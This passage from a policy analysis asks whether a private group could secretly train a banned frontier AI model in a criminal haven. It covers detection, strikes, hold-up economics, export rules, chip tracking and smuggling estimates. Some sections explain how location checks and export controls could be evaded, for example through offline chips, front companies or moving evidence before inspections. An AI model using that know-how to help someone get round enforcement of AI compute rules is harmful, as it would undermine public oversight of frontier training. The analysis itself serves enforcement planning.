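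The method misses some sites and can misjudge others. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 79%. This is partly because the institute concentrates on large, recent sites, but analysts also find sites below 100 megawatts harder to locate. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. The analysts also once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building because they had misidentified its cooling system.

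Nearly all of this experience comes from companies that weren't trying to hide. A developer in a haven could avoid announcements, put up a misleading roof or build next to a steelworks that already gives off heat. These measures might well fool outsiders about a 20-megawatt site. At a gigawatt, the developer would have to hide thousands of workers and a power supply that could serve about a million American homes. Abilene occupies 875 acres, more than four times the area of the O'Smach scam complex in Cambodia.

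Satellite images also show little about what the chips are doing. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site, let alone whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. If large data centres stayed legal and only large training runs were banned, inspectors would need other evidence. But a gigawatt of AI chips with no known customers in a militia's territory would be suspicious even without that evidence.

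### When a visible site can be stopped

A site can keep operating after it has been found. Researchers and journalists photographed the scam compounds around Myawaddy for years while builders kept enlarging them. Foreign governments knew where the compounds were but lacked either the means to act in territory they didn't control or a strong enough reason to do so.

A data centre would be easier to stop than a scam group in one important respect, because all of its computing depends on a small amount of supporting equipment. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, lists cooling systems, transformers and generators as parts whose loss can take a large computing cluster offline. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the wait for a large transformer in North America averages more than two years and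 can reach five. A scam group can get by on a few generators, but no stock of small generators could replace a data centre's gigawatt supply.

An attacker can also destroy more at once at a frontier training site than at a scam compound. Scam compounds can be bombed, as Thailand's attack at O'Smach showed, but a group that escapes with its staff and phones can start again elsewhere. A strike on a frontier site could damage billions of dollars' worth of hardware and end the training run.

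Iran has shown that a government may be willing to attack data centres. On 1 March 2026, its drones directly hit two facilities in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and a strike near a third AWS facility, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited the sites' support for American military and intelligence networks, according to Abuwasel's *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026).

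Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running. The strikes impaired two of the UAE region's three zones at once. Dalatey (2026) reported in *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War* that AWS still could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of the UAE zones more than six months later. The company told customers to move their data elsewhere and gave no date for finishing the repairs. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi.

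These were ordinary cloud sites, and Iran attacked them during a war with the United States and Israel. A government enforcing a ban in peacetime would have to bomb a country it was not at war with, perhaps one that had signed the same agreement. It might do so if it believed the planned model threatened its survival. If it saw the training run as just another treaty violation, it would more likely protest and impose sanctions, and the site could last as long as Shwe Kokko has. The government would at least have time to act, since construction would probably be visible for a year or more before training could begin.

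Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming equipment and air defence as ways to protect a site, all of them costly and none reliable against repeated swarms of cheap drones. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (2026), but these would still need cooling equipment and power lines above ground. The UAE, a wealthy state with a modern air force, could not keep drones away from its data centres, so a border militia would probably do worse.

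Insurers reacted quickly to the war. Many commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so owners need separate war cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of this cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that were a yearly price for a whole $38 billion site, the premium would be $1.9 billion, more than three times the site's electricity bill. Insurers also reduced the amount they were willing to cover, so an owner might be unable to insure the whole site at any price.

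War risk alone may not drive legal investors away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested a scenario in which a short war delayed construction by six months and yearly insurance premiums were 0.5% of capital spending. Returns in the UAE fell from about 3.5% above US returns to 1.7% below them. With a year's delay and premiums of 1%, they fell to 7.8% below. Both results assume that insurance is available. No ordinary insurer could lawfully cover a banned training run, so the run's owner would bear the whole loss.

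## Investing where protection can be withdrawn

The main danger for the uninsured owner of a banned training site is losing the host's protection. Outsiders can force the host to act, as China did in Myanmar in early 2025, or the host can decide that it would gain more by raising its price or taking the site. Economists have studied the second danger for decades, mostly in legal businesses such as copper mines and newspaper printing.

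### Hold-up

When someone has paid for equipment that is expensive to move, anyone whose cooperation they need to use it can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the example of a printing press owner who installs the press for a newspaper publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the other $4,000 repays the purchase. If moved elsewhere, the press would earn only $1,000 a day after running costs.

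Nobody would have installed the press for less than $5,500. Once it is in place, though, the owner does better by staying than by leaving as long as the publisher pays more than $2,500, so the publisher can push the price down by almost $3,000. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can cut the price by only about $2,000 before the owner switches.

In a haven, the protector can use the same tactic by cutting the power or closing the road. Suppose a site cost $44 billion, the typical price of one gigawatt of server capacity, and the owner could recover 20% of that by leaving. If the site is still worth what it cost, the owner would rather pay the protector anything up to about $35 billion than abandon it. A rival bidder helps the press owner, but if two armed groups could each offer protection in a territory, they are probably fighting over it. The protector may well have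 a rival bidder, because governments enforcing the ban could offer it money, recognition or relief from sanctions in return for closing the site.

Klein and colleagues discuss several remedies for hold-up. The parties can sign a contract that a court will enforce, but no developer could sue a militia for failing to protect an illegal project. The investor can threaten to take future business elsewhere, which works only if the host expects future business. Or one party can own both assets, which in a haven would mean that the host owned the data centre. Investors who fear hold-up also choose assets that tie them down less, as scam groups do when they rent rooms and buy second-hand phones.

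### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who ran Harvard University's research project on multinational companies, described a similar pattern between companies and governments in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarise it in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, a mining or oil company starts with more bargaining power because it can invest in several countries, so the government offers good terms to attract it. Once the company has built the mine, its assets are stuck in the country, and the government raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the business. According to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), a review of Vernon's work, the host government judges the company after entry by what it has contributed recently.

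The theory fitted the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s, but even then some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received no compensation.

Later tests gave Vernon's argument less support. Eden and colleagues report much weaker results for manufacturing, especially in high technology, where the host still needs the company's knowledge and its next investment. Mexico's bargaining power over foreign car makers was strongest before they entered and fell as they became part of the local economy. In India between 1973 and 1985, companies with larger and more technologically advanced investments did better at keeping their terms over the long run.

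A data centre is as fixed as a mine but needs as much expertise as an advanced factory, so it is hard to say whether the record of mines or of factories is the better guide. A militia that seized one could not train a model without the owner's engineers and software, which would give the owner some bargaining power. But the militia could profit without running the site, by selling the chips or charging more to leave the power on. The owner would also lack most of the defences that worked for legal companies. Kennecott had allies who could speak for it openly, and the Mexican car makers could promise years of new technology, while a group that wants one forbidden model has much less to promise.

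Being squeezed also gives an investor a reason to interfere in the host's politics. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) models a country whose resource income is divided between a foreign company and the local elite. In the model, whichever group governs captures every visible dollar that it stops the company from taking abroad, whether the country is a democracy or a dictatorship. Waiting for a better government therefore isn't enough to solve the company's problem, and it has an incentive to influence who rules by whatever means it has.

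### When a ruler leaves property alone

Some criminal hosts do leave their clients alone for years. Olson (1993) offers an explanation in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. He starts with China in the 1920s, where many people preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to bandits who robbed them once and moved on. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit would take whatever he left. A stationary bandit, who controls the area and expects to stay, gains by taking only part of what people earn, so that they keep producing, and by keeping other thieves away.

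The militias around Myawaddy, which protect scam groups for a share of their income, look like stationary bandits. Olson also gives a rule for when such bandits stop limiting what they take: a ruler gains by confiscating an asset if the tax it would yield during his remaining time in power is less than its total value.

A scam operation passes this test easily. At the average income estimated earlier, 1,000 workers would bring in $133 million a year, and the militia's reported share of about 18% would be $24 million. The workers' phones and computers might be worth less than $270,000. Even if the income estimate is ten times too high, a militia leader who cares only about the next 12 months would make more from the militia's share than from seizing the equipment. He might still be tempted to take the group's cash.

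The data centre does much worse. Suppose the host could sell the seized hardware for $8.8 billion, the same amount the owner could recover. If the site served paying customers at full capacity, an 18% share of its income would be about $4.3 billion a year, so the host would have to expect at least two more years in control to earn more from that share than from seizure. A banned training run brings in no money until it ends, so the owner would have to pay the host out of capital. A militia might struggle to sell that many chips, which would make seizure less attractive, but even $1 billion would be more than the whole Border Guard Force was thought to receive from scams in a year.

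Nobody could fully believe a promise by the host never to confiscate anything because, as Olson argues, an autocrat can overrule every judge and may lose power at any time. He found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had all respected property and contracts.

Real stationary bandits may care less about revenue than Olson's theory assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the theory treats the stationary bandit almost as a profit-maximising business, and cites Stalin and Mao as real examples. Olson does allow for rulers who spend what they collect on military power and prestige. For an AI developer, such a host could be safer or more dangerous than one that mainly wants revenue. It might protect the site at a financial loss because it wanted the model, and then take the model.

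### Why illegal firms stay small

Even a developer who trusted the host would have to raise the money. In *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, published by the National Institute of Justice in 1985, the economist Peter Reuter asked what happens to a business when its product becomes illegal. He had studied illegal lotteries, bookmaking and loansharking in New York and found many small, often short-lived firms rather than the powerful monopolies described in popular accounts.

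Reuter thought the lack of outside finance was possibly the most important reason. A bank that lends an airline money can check its audited accounts and repossess its planes. An illegal firm keeps as few records as it can, and no reputable auditor will examine them. A lender can't hold the firm's equipment as security without taking it out of use. The loan is really to one person, and it may go unpaid if that person dies or is arrested. Careful criminals can't prove that they are careful, so lenders charge everyone for the risks that reckless ones take, and the careful ones stop borrowing.

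An illegal firm therefore has to fund its growth from its own profits. This hardly restricts a heroin importer, who may double the firm's capital with each successful deal, or a scam group, which may earn back the price of a trafficked worker in a week. But a developer that has to spend tens of billions of dollars before it has anything to sell can't grow this way. The cryptocurrency that the United States seized from Cambodia's Prince Group was one of the largest hoards ever linked to scams, and it would have paid for about a third of a gigawatt site.

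Secrecy also limits the size of illegal firms. Every employee can trade information for leniency, so the head of an illegal firm keeps work groups small and lets few people know who is in charge. A building site with thousands of workers can't be organized this way. Owners of illegal firms also plan over shorter periods, because they expect arrests and can't easily sell the business when they leave. Reuter noted that industries with a lot of fixed capital would suffer most from the threat of seizure.

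His evidence comes from street-level services in one American city, and he claimed only that illegality makes firms smaller. He made an exception for places where one corrupt agency controls all law enforcement, because that agency can protect a single large operator and suppress the rest. This exception closely resembles a safe haven. By 1970, New York had several agencies that could investigate gambling, and paying one of them gave little protection from the others. Scam compounds with thousands of workers exist because in parts of Kayin State and Cambodia one protector is enough, at least for a time. Shunda Park lost everything when a rebel army that its militia host didn't control stormed the site. A frontier training site would attract the attention of many foreign governments, so its owner would be more like New York's bookmakers, who couldn't pay off every agency that might investigate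 them.

### What withdrawal risk costs

A simple formula turns withdrawal risk, the yearly chance of losing protection, into an average yearly cost:

Expected yearly loss = withdrawal risk × unrecoverable share × capital

The table compares the $44 billion data centre with a fairly expensive scam site whose operators can move most of its assets to a new location. The risks and the shares of each investment that can't be recovered are assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes as they vary.

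| | Data centre | Scam site |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $44 billion | $20 million |
| Unrecoverable share | 80% | 20% |
| Loss if protection ends | $35.2 billion | $4 million |
| Expected yearly loss at 5% risk | $1.8 billion | $0.2 million |
| Expected yearly loss at 30% risk | $10.6 billion | $1.2 million |

At 30%, the data centre's owner loses an average of 24% of the capital each year and the scam group loses 6%. The difference in income matters more than the difference in these rates. If the scam site had 1,000 workers, each bringing in the average estimated earlier, its expected loss of $1.2 million would be less than 1% of its yearly takings. The data centre's expected loss would be more than the yearly cost of owning and running a legal site of the same size, about $9.7 billion on Epoch AI's figures.

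Even the 5% risk costs about three times what the developer would save each year by building at Chinese rather than American construction prices. To break even, the developer would need a host whose protection had less than a 2% chance of ending in any year. But a banned project can't choose a safe legal site, so its owner's alternatives are a hidden site in an ordinary country or not training the model at all.

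An 80% unrecoverable share means the owner gets back $8.8 billion, or about 29% of what the computing hardware cost. With weeks of warning and a willing buyer, the owner might recover more. After a surprise raid, the owner would recover nothing. The formula overstates losses in later years because chips lose value as they age.

The risk that protection will be withdrawn is much harder to estimate. Shwe Kokko has lasted about nine years. If protection had a 30% chance of ending each year, only 4% of sites would last that long, compared with 63% at a 5% risk. Shwe Kokko's survival seems to be only weak evidence for the lower figure, because the site is well known partly because it survived. Around Myawaddy, outside forces took KK Park and Shunda Park within about five weeks in late 2025. If both were among the 21 compounds that C4ADS knew of there, and no others were taken, roughly 10% were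 lost that year.

To narrow the range, researchers would need to record when every compound they could trace opened and closed, including those that closed within months. They would also need to know why each one lost protection, how much warning its operators had and which assets they saved. These results would probably understate the risk to a data centre, which is worth more to seize and would give foreign governments a stronger reason to act.

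### One training run instead of many years

A group that wanted only one model would need the site for a few years at most, so how long it could operate as a data centre would hardly matter. Suppose building takes two years, training takes four months, and the risk of losing protection is a constant 30% a year. The chance of finishing is then 0.7 raised to the power of 2.33, or about 44%, and it is much higher for shorter projects.

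| Yearly withdrawal risk | Two years of building, then training | Eight months of building, then training | Training at an existing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| 10% | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| 30% | 44% | 70% | 89% |
| 60% | 12% | 40% | 74% |

The eight-month column uses the time from clearing land to installing the first chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis, a pace that a haven is very unlikely to match.

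Many of the failures would also cost fairly little, because the chips usually arrive near the end of construction. Suppose the owner spends $14 billion evenly over two years on buildings and electrical equipment, can recover none of it, and receives $30 billion of hardware just before training starts. A failure during construction then costs about $7 billion on average. A failure during training costs $35 billion after the owner recovers the usual 20% of the total, and so does a success if the owner then abandons the site. At a 30% yearly risk of failure, the average attempt costs $21 billion, and each finished model costs about $48 billion including failed attempts.

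With no withdrawal risk, the same one-off project would cost $35 billion. The risk adds a little over a third to that, which is significant but unlikely to deter a buyer who could pay $35 billion. Building a site for a single run wastes more money. Four months at a legal site of this size would cost about $3 billion, because its owner could use it for other work before and afterwards.

A buyer might accept these odds if it valued one model at more than $48 billion, had no legal way to get it and could survive losing most of the money on the first attempt. A government that thought the model would decide a war might qualify, as might a very rich group that wanted it for reasons other than profit, but an ordinary criminal organisation could not afford the attempt.

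Planning a single run also weakens the host's reason to behave well. Olson's stationary bandit is patient because he expects to keep collecting, whereas this host knows that its client will leave within 28 months. A calculating host would wait until the chips had arrived and then threaten to seize them, so the risk of seizure may be low during construction and very high during training. To make waiting as profitable as seizing $8.8 billion of hardware, the owner would have to pay about $3.8 billion a year from the first day. The owner could instead offer a large payment at the end, but the host would then have to trust a client who could copy the weights abroad and leave without paying. Developers also limit their losses by saving copies of the weights at intervals during training, so a group that lost the site in the third month could continue the run elsewhere if it had the hardware.

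Renting an existing data centre would improve a group's odds more than any promise by the host. Even with a 30% yearly risk of losing protection, a group that rented one for four months would have an 89% chance of finishing. As with a scam group that rents its rooms, the landlord would own the assets that can't be moved. But somebody must already have put tens of billions of dollars into a place where protection is for sale, and the five largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking are all in the United States. The more likely case is a legal data centre in a country that signed the ban but enforced it badly. The data centre would already be built, so no construction work would alert inspectors.

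### When the host commits itself

A host that wanted the project badly enough could make a commitment that would be damaging to break. It might guarantee the electricity, defend the site against attack and bring the chips through its own customs. Investors in legal projects can often rely on a bilateral investment treaty, which limits a government's freedom to change the terms later. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal treat such treaties as a solution to hold-up, though they argue that signing them may leave poor countries worse off. A tribunal would be very unlikely to award damages over a training run that both governments had banned, so a haven would have to make its promise believable in some other way.

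An investor can give the host a reason to keep protecting a project by sharing ownership of it. The Border Guard Force had a stake in Shwe Kokko through its joint venture with a businessman, and a host that owns half a data centre loses money if it cuts the power. The investor can also buy influence over the host, but that ties the project to particular politicians. In Cambodia, even Chen Zhi, the Prince Group's wealthy chairman, eventually lost his protection.

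A full guarantee would require much more from the host than a profit-sharing deal. The host would have to order its power company to put the site ahead of other customers, station air defences around it and accept sanctions for importing the chips. A militia or a provincial police chief can't do these things. A government that did them would carry much of the cost and most of the diplomatic risk, and would surely expect to control the result. This would be a state project regardless of who held the lease, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty already treats state projects as a separate threat.

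The argument about havens applies to groups that buy tolerance from a host who can withdraw it. A government that supplies the power and defends the site has committed itself to the project, so the argument is no reason to worry less about state-sponsored training. But counting every successful site as a state project would make the argument impossible to disprove. Observers could decide each case by asking who paid for the chips, who would bear the loss and who could order the run to stop. The argument would be wrong if a private group bought its own chips, paid for power like any other customer and finished a frontier run with nothing from the host except tolerance.

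A host that at first tolerated a data centre could start managing it once it understood what the site was for, much as Russia has moved from tolerating ransomware groups to managing them. For the owner, this would be the most extreme form of hold-up. Governments trying to enforce a ban would be little better off than if the owner had succeeded, because a host that kept the engineers and the power supply could finish the training run itself.

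## Obtaining enough AI chips

Even a legal developer with the roughly $30 billion needed for a gigawatt site's computing hardware may be unable to buy it, because few companies can make the best AI chips and large customers order much of the output in advance. The cost estimates so far leave out this constraint. A haven group would also have to get round US export controls. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China despite these controls, but it is less clear that a criminal group could divert enough of those chips to a haven.

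### From chips to a working cluster

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips on the open market but manufactures none of them. It relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan, which made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory beside the processor. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell then assemble the parts into servers. A shortage at any stage limits everyone's supply, and a rich buyer can't solve it by hiring another factory.

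When chips are scarce, suppliers tend to favour customers who order far ahead and will buy the next generation too. A large cloud company can commit to years of purchases, but a group that wants a single delivery and can't say where the chips are going has little to offer except a higher price.

The buyer also needs parts that work together. A pretraining run needs very fast switches and cables that connect the servers and match their hardware. Someone who buys from many small dealers may end up with several generations of chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were split about evenly between H100s and the newer B200s and B300s. This mix works for many separate jobs, but in a single large run the faster chips often sit idle until the slower ones finish.

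Large clusters break down often. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, or nearly eight a day, mostly because of hardware faults. A legal owner can send failed parts back to the supplier, but a smuggler's customer would have to buy spare servers and strip them for parts. Software is less of a problem because most of the software Nvidia publishes is free to download, though the company's engineers wouldn't knowingly help an illegal site fix its faults.

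### US export rules in late 2026

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The restrictions also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might send them elsewhere. The rule exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction. Thailand's inclusion affects Kayin State most directly, since scam compounds there have relied on Thai electricity and internet connections. Myanmar and Russia are both under US arms embargoes, and according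 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any embargoed country.

The rule also covers renting, which would otherwise be the easiest way for a haven group to get computing without owning a data centre. A data centre now needs a licence if it uses restricted chips to supply a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face future restrictions.

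The change immediately affected AI cloud business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm of that name had counted $12.58 billion of such business delayed or cancelled by early December. But the threshold depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a haven group could use a company registered elsewhere, and the data centre would have to find out who really owned it.

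The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. This could worry the governments of Thailand and Cambodia, which have exports to lose. A militia leader has no such trade with the United States, so the threat would affect him only if it led a neighbouring country or a national government to restrain him.

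None of these rules prohibits training a large model. They are meant to keep computing power from China and other countries that the United States regards as threats. To enforce a training ban, governments would have to extend them to private groups everywhere. The November rule also formally repealed a 2025 regulation that set export controls on some AI model weights, though the government had never enforced it.

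### Proposals to track chips

An exporter usually knows who bought a chip but not where it is a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check a chip's location. Senators are considering it and two other chip security bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text of the defence bill in December 2026.

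In the most demanding method of checking a chip's location, the chip replies to signals from servers at known locations. Signals in a cable have a maximum speed, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, for example, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The bill would also accept weaker methods, such as statements from the company or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner can move the evidence before a scheduled inspection. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

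The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The cost looks manageable. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 extra servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year in total.

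CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that location checks would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. The haven of Shwe Kokko, for example, lies just across a river from Thailand, so a check accurate to a few hundred kilometres could not tell which side of the border a chip was on. A chip kept offline would stop replying, so regulators would know it was missing but not where it was. If 10,000 chips stopped replying at once, though, someone would probably visit their last known address. The bill would not cover most chips already abroad, because it applies only to chips exported or transferred after the requirement begins.

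### Smuggling and theft

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a server reseller in California. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over restricted servers that allegedly went to China. An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold them to the Chinese government. Prosecutors say that the servers travelled through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with false documents about their destination, and that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

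In a larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that one of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

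Sun's plea doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of them there, all in spring 2025, although prosecutors seem to believe that most of the rest also went there. Proven cases involve much smaller amounts. For example, a plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

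Some suspected cases may have innocent explanations. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The non-profit C4ADS (2026) says that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. The missing 50,000 chips could be somewhere legal, and Epoch AI's calculations include the possibility that none went to China.

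Thieves are another source of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that between June and October 2026, organised gangs stole more than $100 million of data centre equipment on its way to customers, including $38 million in a single incident in Reno, Nevada. Stolen hardware might appeal to a criminal group because nobody has to invent a legitimate buyer. But building a cluster from it would be hard, because the thieves take whatever is on the lorry, and some of it may not contain AI chips.

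### Estimates of total smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. It is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with publicly alleged cases, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers that figure to account for allegations that may be false or chips that never arrived, then raises it to account for undiscovered cases. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the smuggling, but it considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, some of whom described orders of 200 or 300 chips.

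Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI's second method draws on the same work.

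SemiAnalysis, citing its own data, gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. That would be between one and two million H100-equivalents, depending on the generation of chip. The figure is also more recent, so it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Forecasters have underestimated chip smuggling before. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that, without new government countermeasures, a determined effort might bring in about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025, with 200,000 at the top of its range. Epoch AI's central estimate for that year is 280,000, so it would be unwise to assume that smugglers have now reached their limit.

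### Comparison with the largest site

In one transaction, EarthMade allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, the $300 million in the whole alleged scheme would buy about 1,070 servers. If each holds eight chips, as many H100 servers do, the scheme involved roughly 8,500 chips.

Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's November ranking, has the computing capacity of 1,475,000 H100s. The EarthMade servers would have about 0.6% of that capacity if all their chips were H100s, or about 0.2% if they were all A100s, the previous generation.

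| Source of chips | Status | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Plea deal | 1,776 | 0.1% |
| Thefts in transit, $100 million | Press reports | about 2,800 if all were servers like EarthMade's | 0.2% |
| EarthMade, $300 million | Indictment | about 8,500 | 0.6% |
| Supermicro case, $2.5 billion | One guilty plea, other charges pending | about 141,000 | 10% |
| All smuggling to China through 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 45% (20 to 108%) |

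The Supermicro figure assumes that every server in the alleged scheme reached China. Even on that assumption, dozens of dealers supplying the entire Chinese market over several years probably delivered less than half the computing capacity of one American site. Those chips also went to many buyers, whereas a frontier training run would need them together.

Less ambitious training runs look far more realistic. A cluster of 8,500 H100s has more chips than the 5,700 needed for the month-long example run described earlier, so it could train models like the leading ones of a few years ago. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would put the cost of the EarthMade servers at $450 million to $600 million. The cryptocurrency that the US government took from Cambodia's Prince Group was worth more than 20 times that.

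At the same markup, the $26 billion of servers and networks in a gigawatt site would cost $39 billion to $52 billion. The extra $13 billion would roughly equal the unrecoverable cost of the site's buildings, and any higher markup would exceed it. This premium would add to the withdrawal risk, because it would also be lost if the host seized the hardware.

### Competing with Chinese buyers

Existing smuggling networks serve companies and institutions in China. Many of those buyers already have data centres, engineers and a reliable electricity supply, so they can use a chip soon after it arrives. Selling restricted American chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers can advertise and customers can compare prices. A group in a criminal safe haven would have to pay the same brokers more to deliver to a place with few of those advantages.

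Smuggling might supply enough chips for a modest cluster. The alleged routes already pass through Southeast Asia, and a broker paid in cryptocurrency may not care whether the chips go to a port or a border town. But 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about a fifth of the total computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China in 2025. At the manufacturer's prices in the Supermicro case, with the usual markup, they would cost $2.7 billion to $3.5 billion, nearly as much as the scam compounds under Myanmar's Border Guard Force were thought to take in a year.

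A group trying to match Colossus 2 would have to buy all the AI chips smuggled into China for about three years at the 2025 rate. Its orders would push up prices and attract attention long before then. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. The chips were apparently diverted despite the inspection, but the case shows how early a supplier may start asking questions.

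Grunewald and Aird thought weak law enforcement in the destination country would make buying chips easier, but they put more weight on whether the country had substantial domestic demand for AI chips, since a large order is less conspicuous there. The ten places they considered most likely as transit points included Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand but not Myanmar, Cambodia or Laos. A haven group would therefore probably buy its chips in an ordinary trading country with ordinary law enforcement, then bring them to the haven.

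Discovery after delivery also matters more to a training project than to a broker. Investigators who catch one shipment can often trace earlier ones through the same seller, which is partly why Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips are detected more often than smuggled drugs. By then the broker has been paid, but the buyer still has to keep the chips running in one place for months, and foreign governments may have an invoice that leads to them.

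A global training ban could make chips cheaper and easier to get, because developers who could no longer train larger models might cancel orders or sell hardware. How far prices fell would depend on demand for inference, which uses the same chips. If ordinary users' demand kept growing, a group in a safe haven would still be bidding against cloud companies and smugglers' existing customers.

### Chinese-made chips

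A group could avoid American export controls by buying chips made in China. These would have no American tracking system, and a Chinese dealer might be able to ship them across a land border to Myanmar or Laos without sending them through Singapore.

The main obstacle is supply. Huawei is China's best-known maker of AI chips. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for tighter controls, puts its output at 200,000 a year, compared with estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20s, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. These figures seem to be from about 2025, and Huawei has probably increased production since. At 200,000 a year, though, it would need more than seven years to make enough chips to match Colossus 2, even if each one equalled an H100. Some of Huawei's supply has also come from abroad, and CSIS reports allegations that it obtained more than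 two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

Using chips other than Nvidia's would also make more work for engineers, because much of the world's training software is written for Nvidia's. A well-staffed Chinese laboratory can adapt that software, but a small team in a haven would have to do so while also keeping the cluster running.

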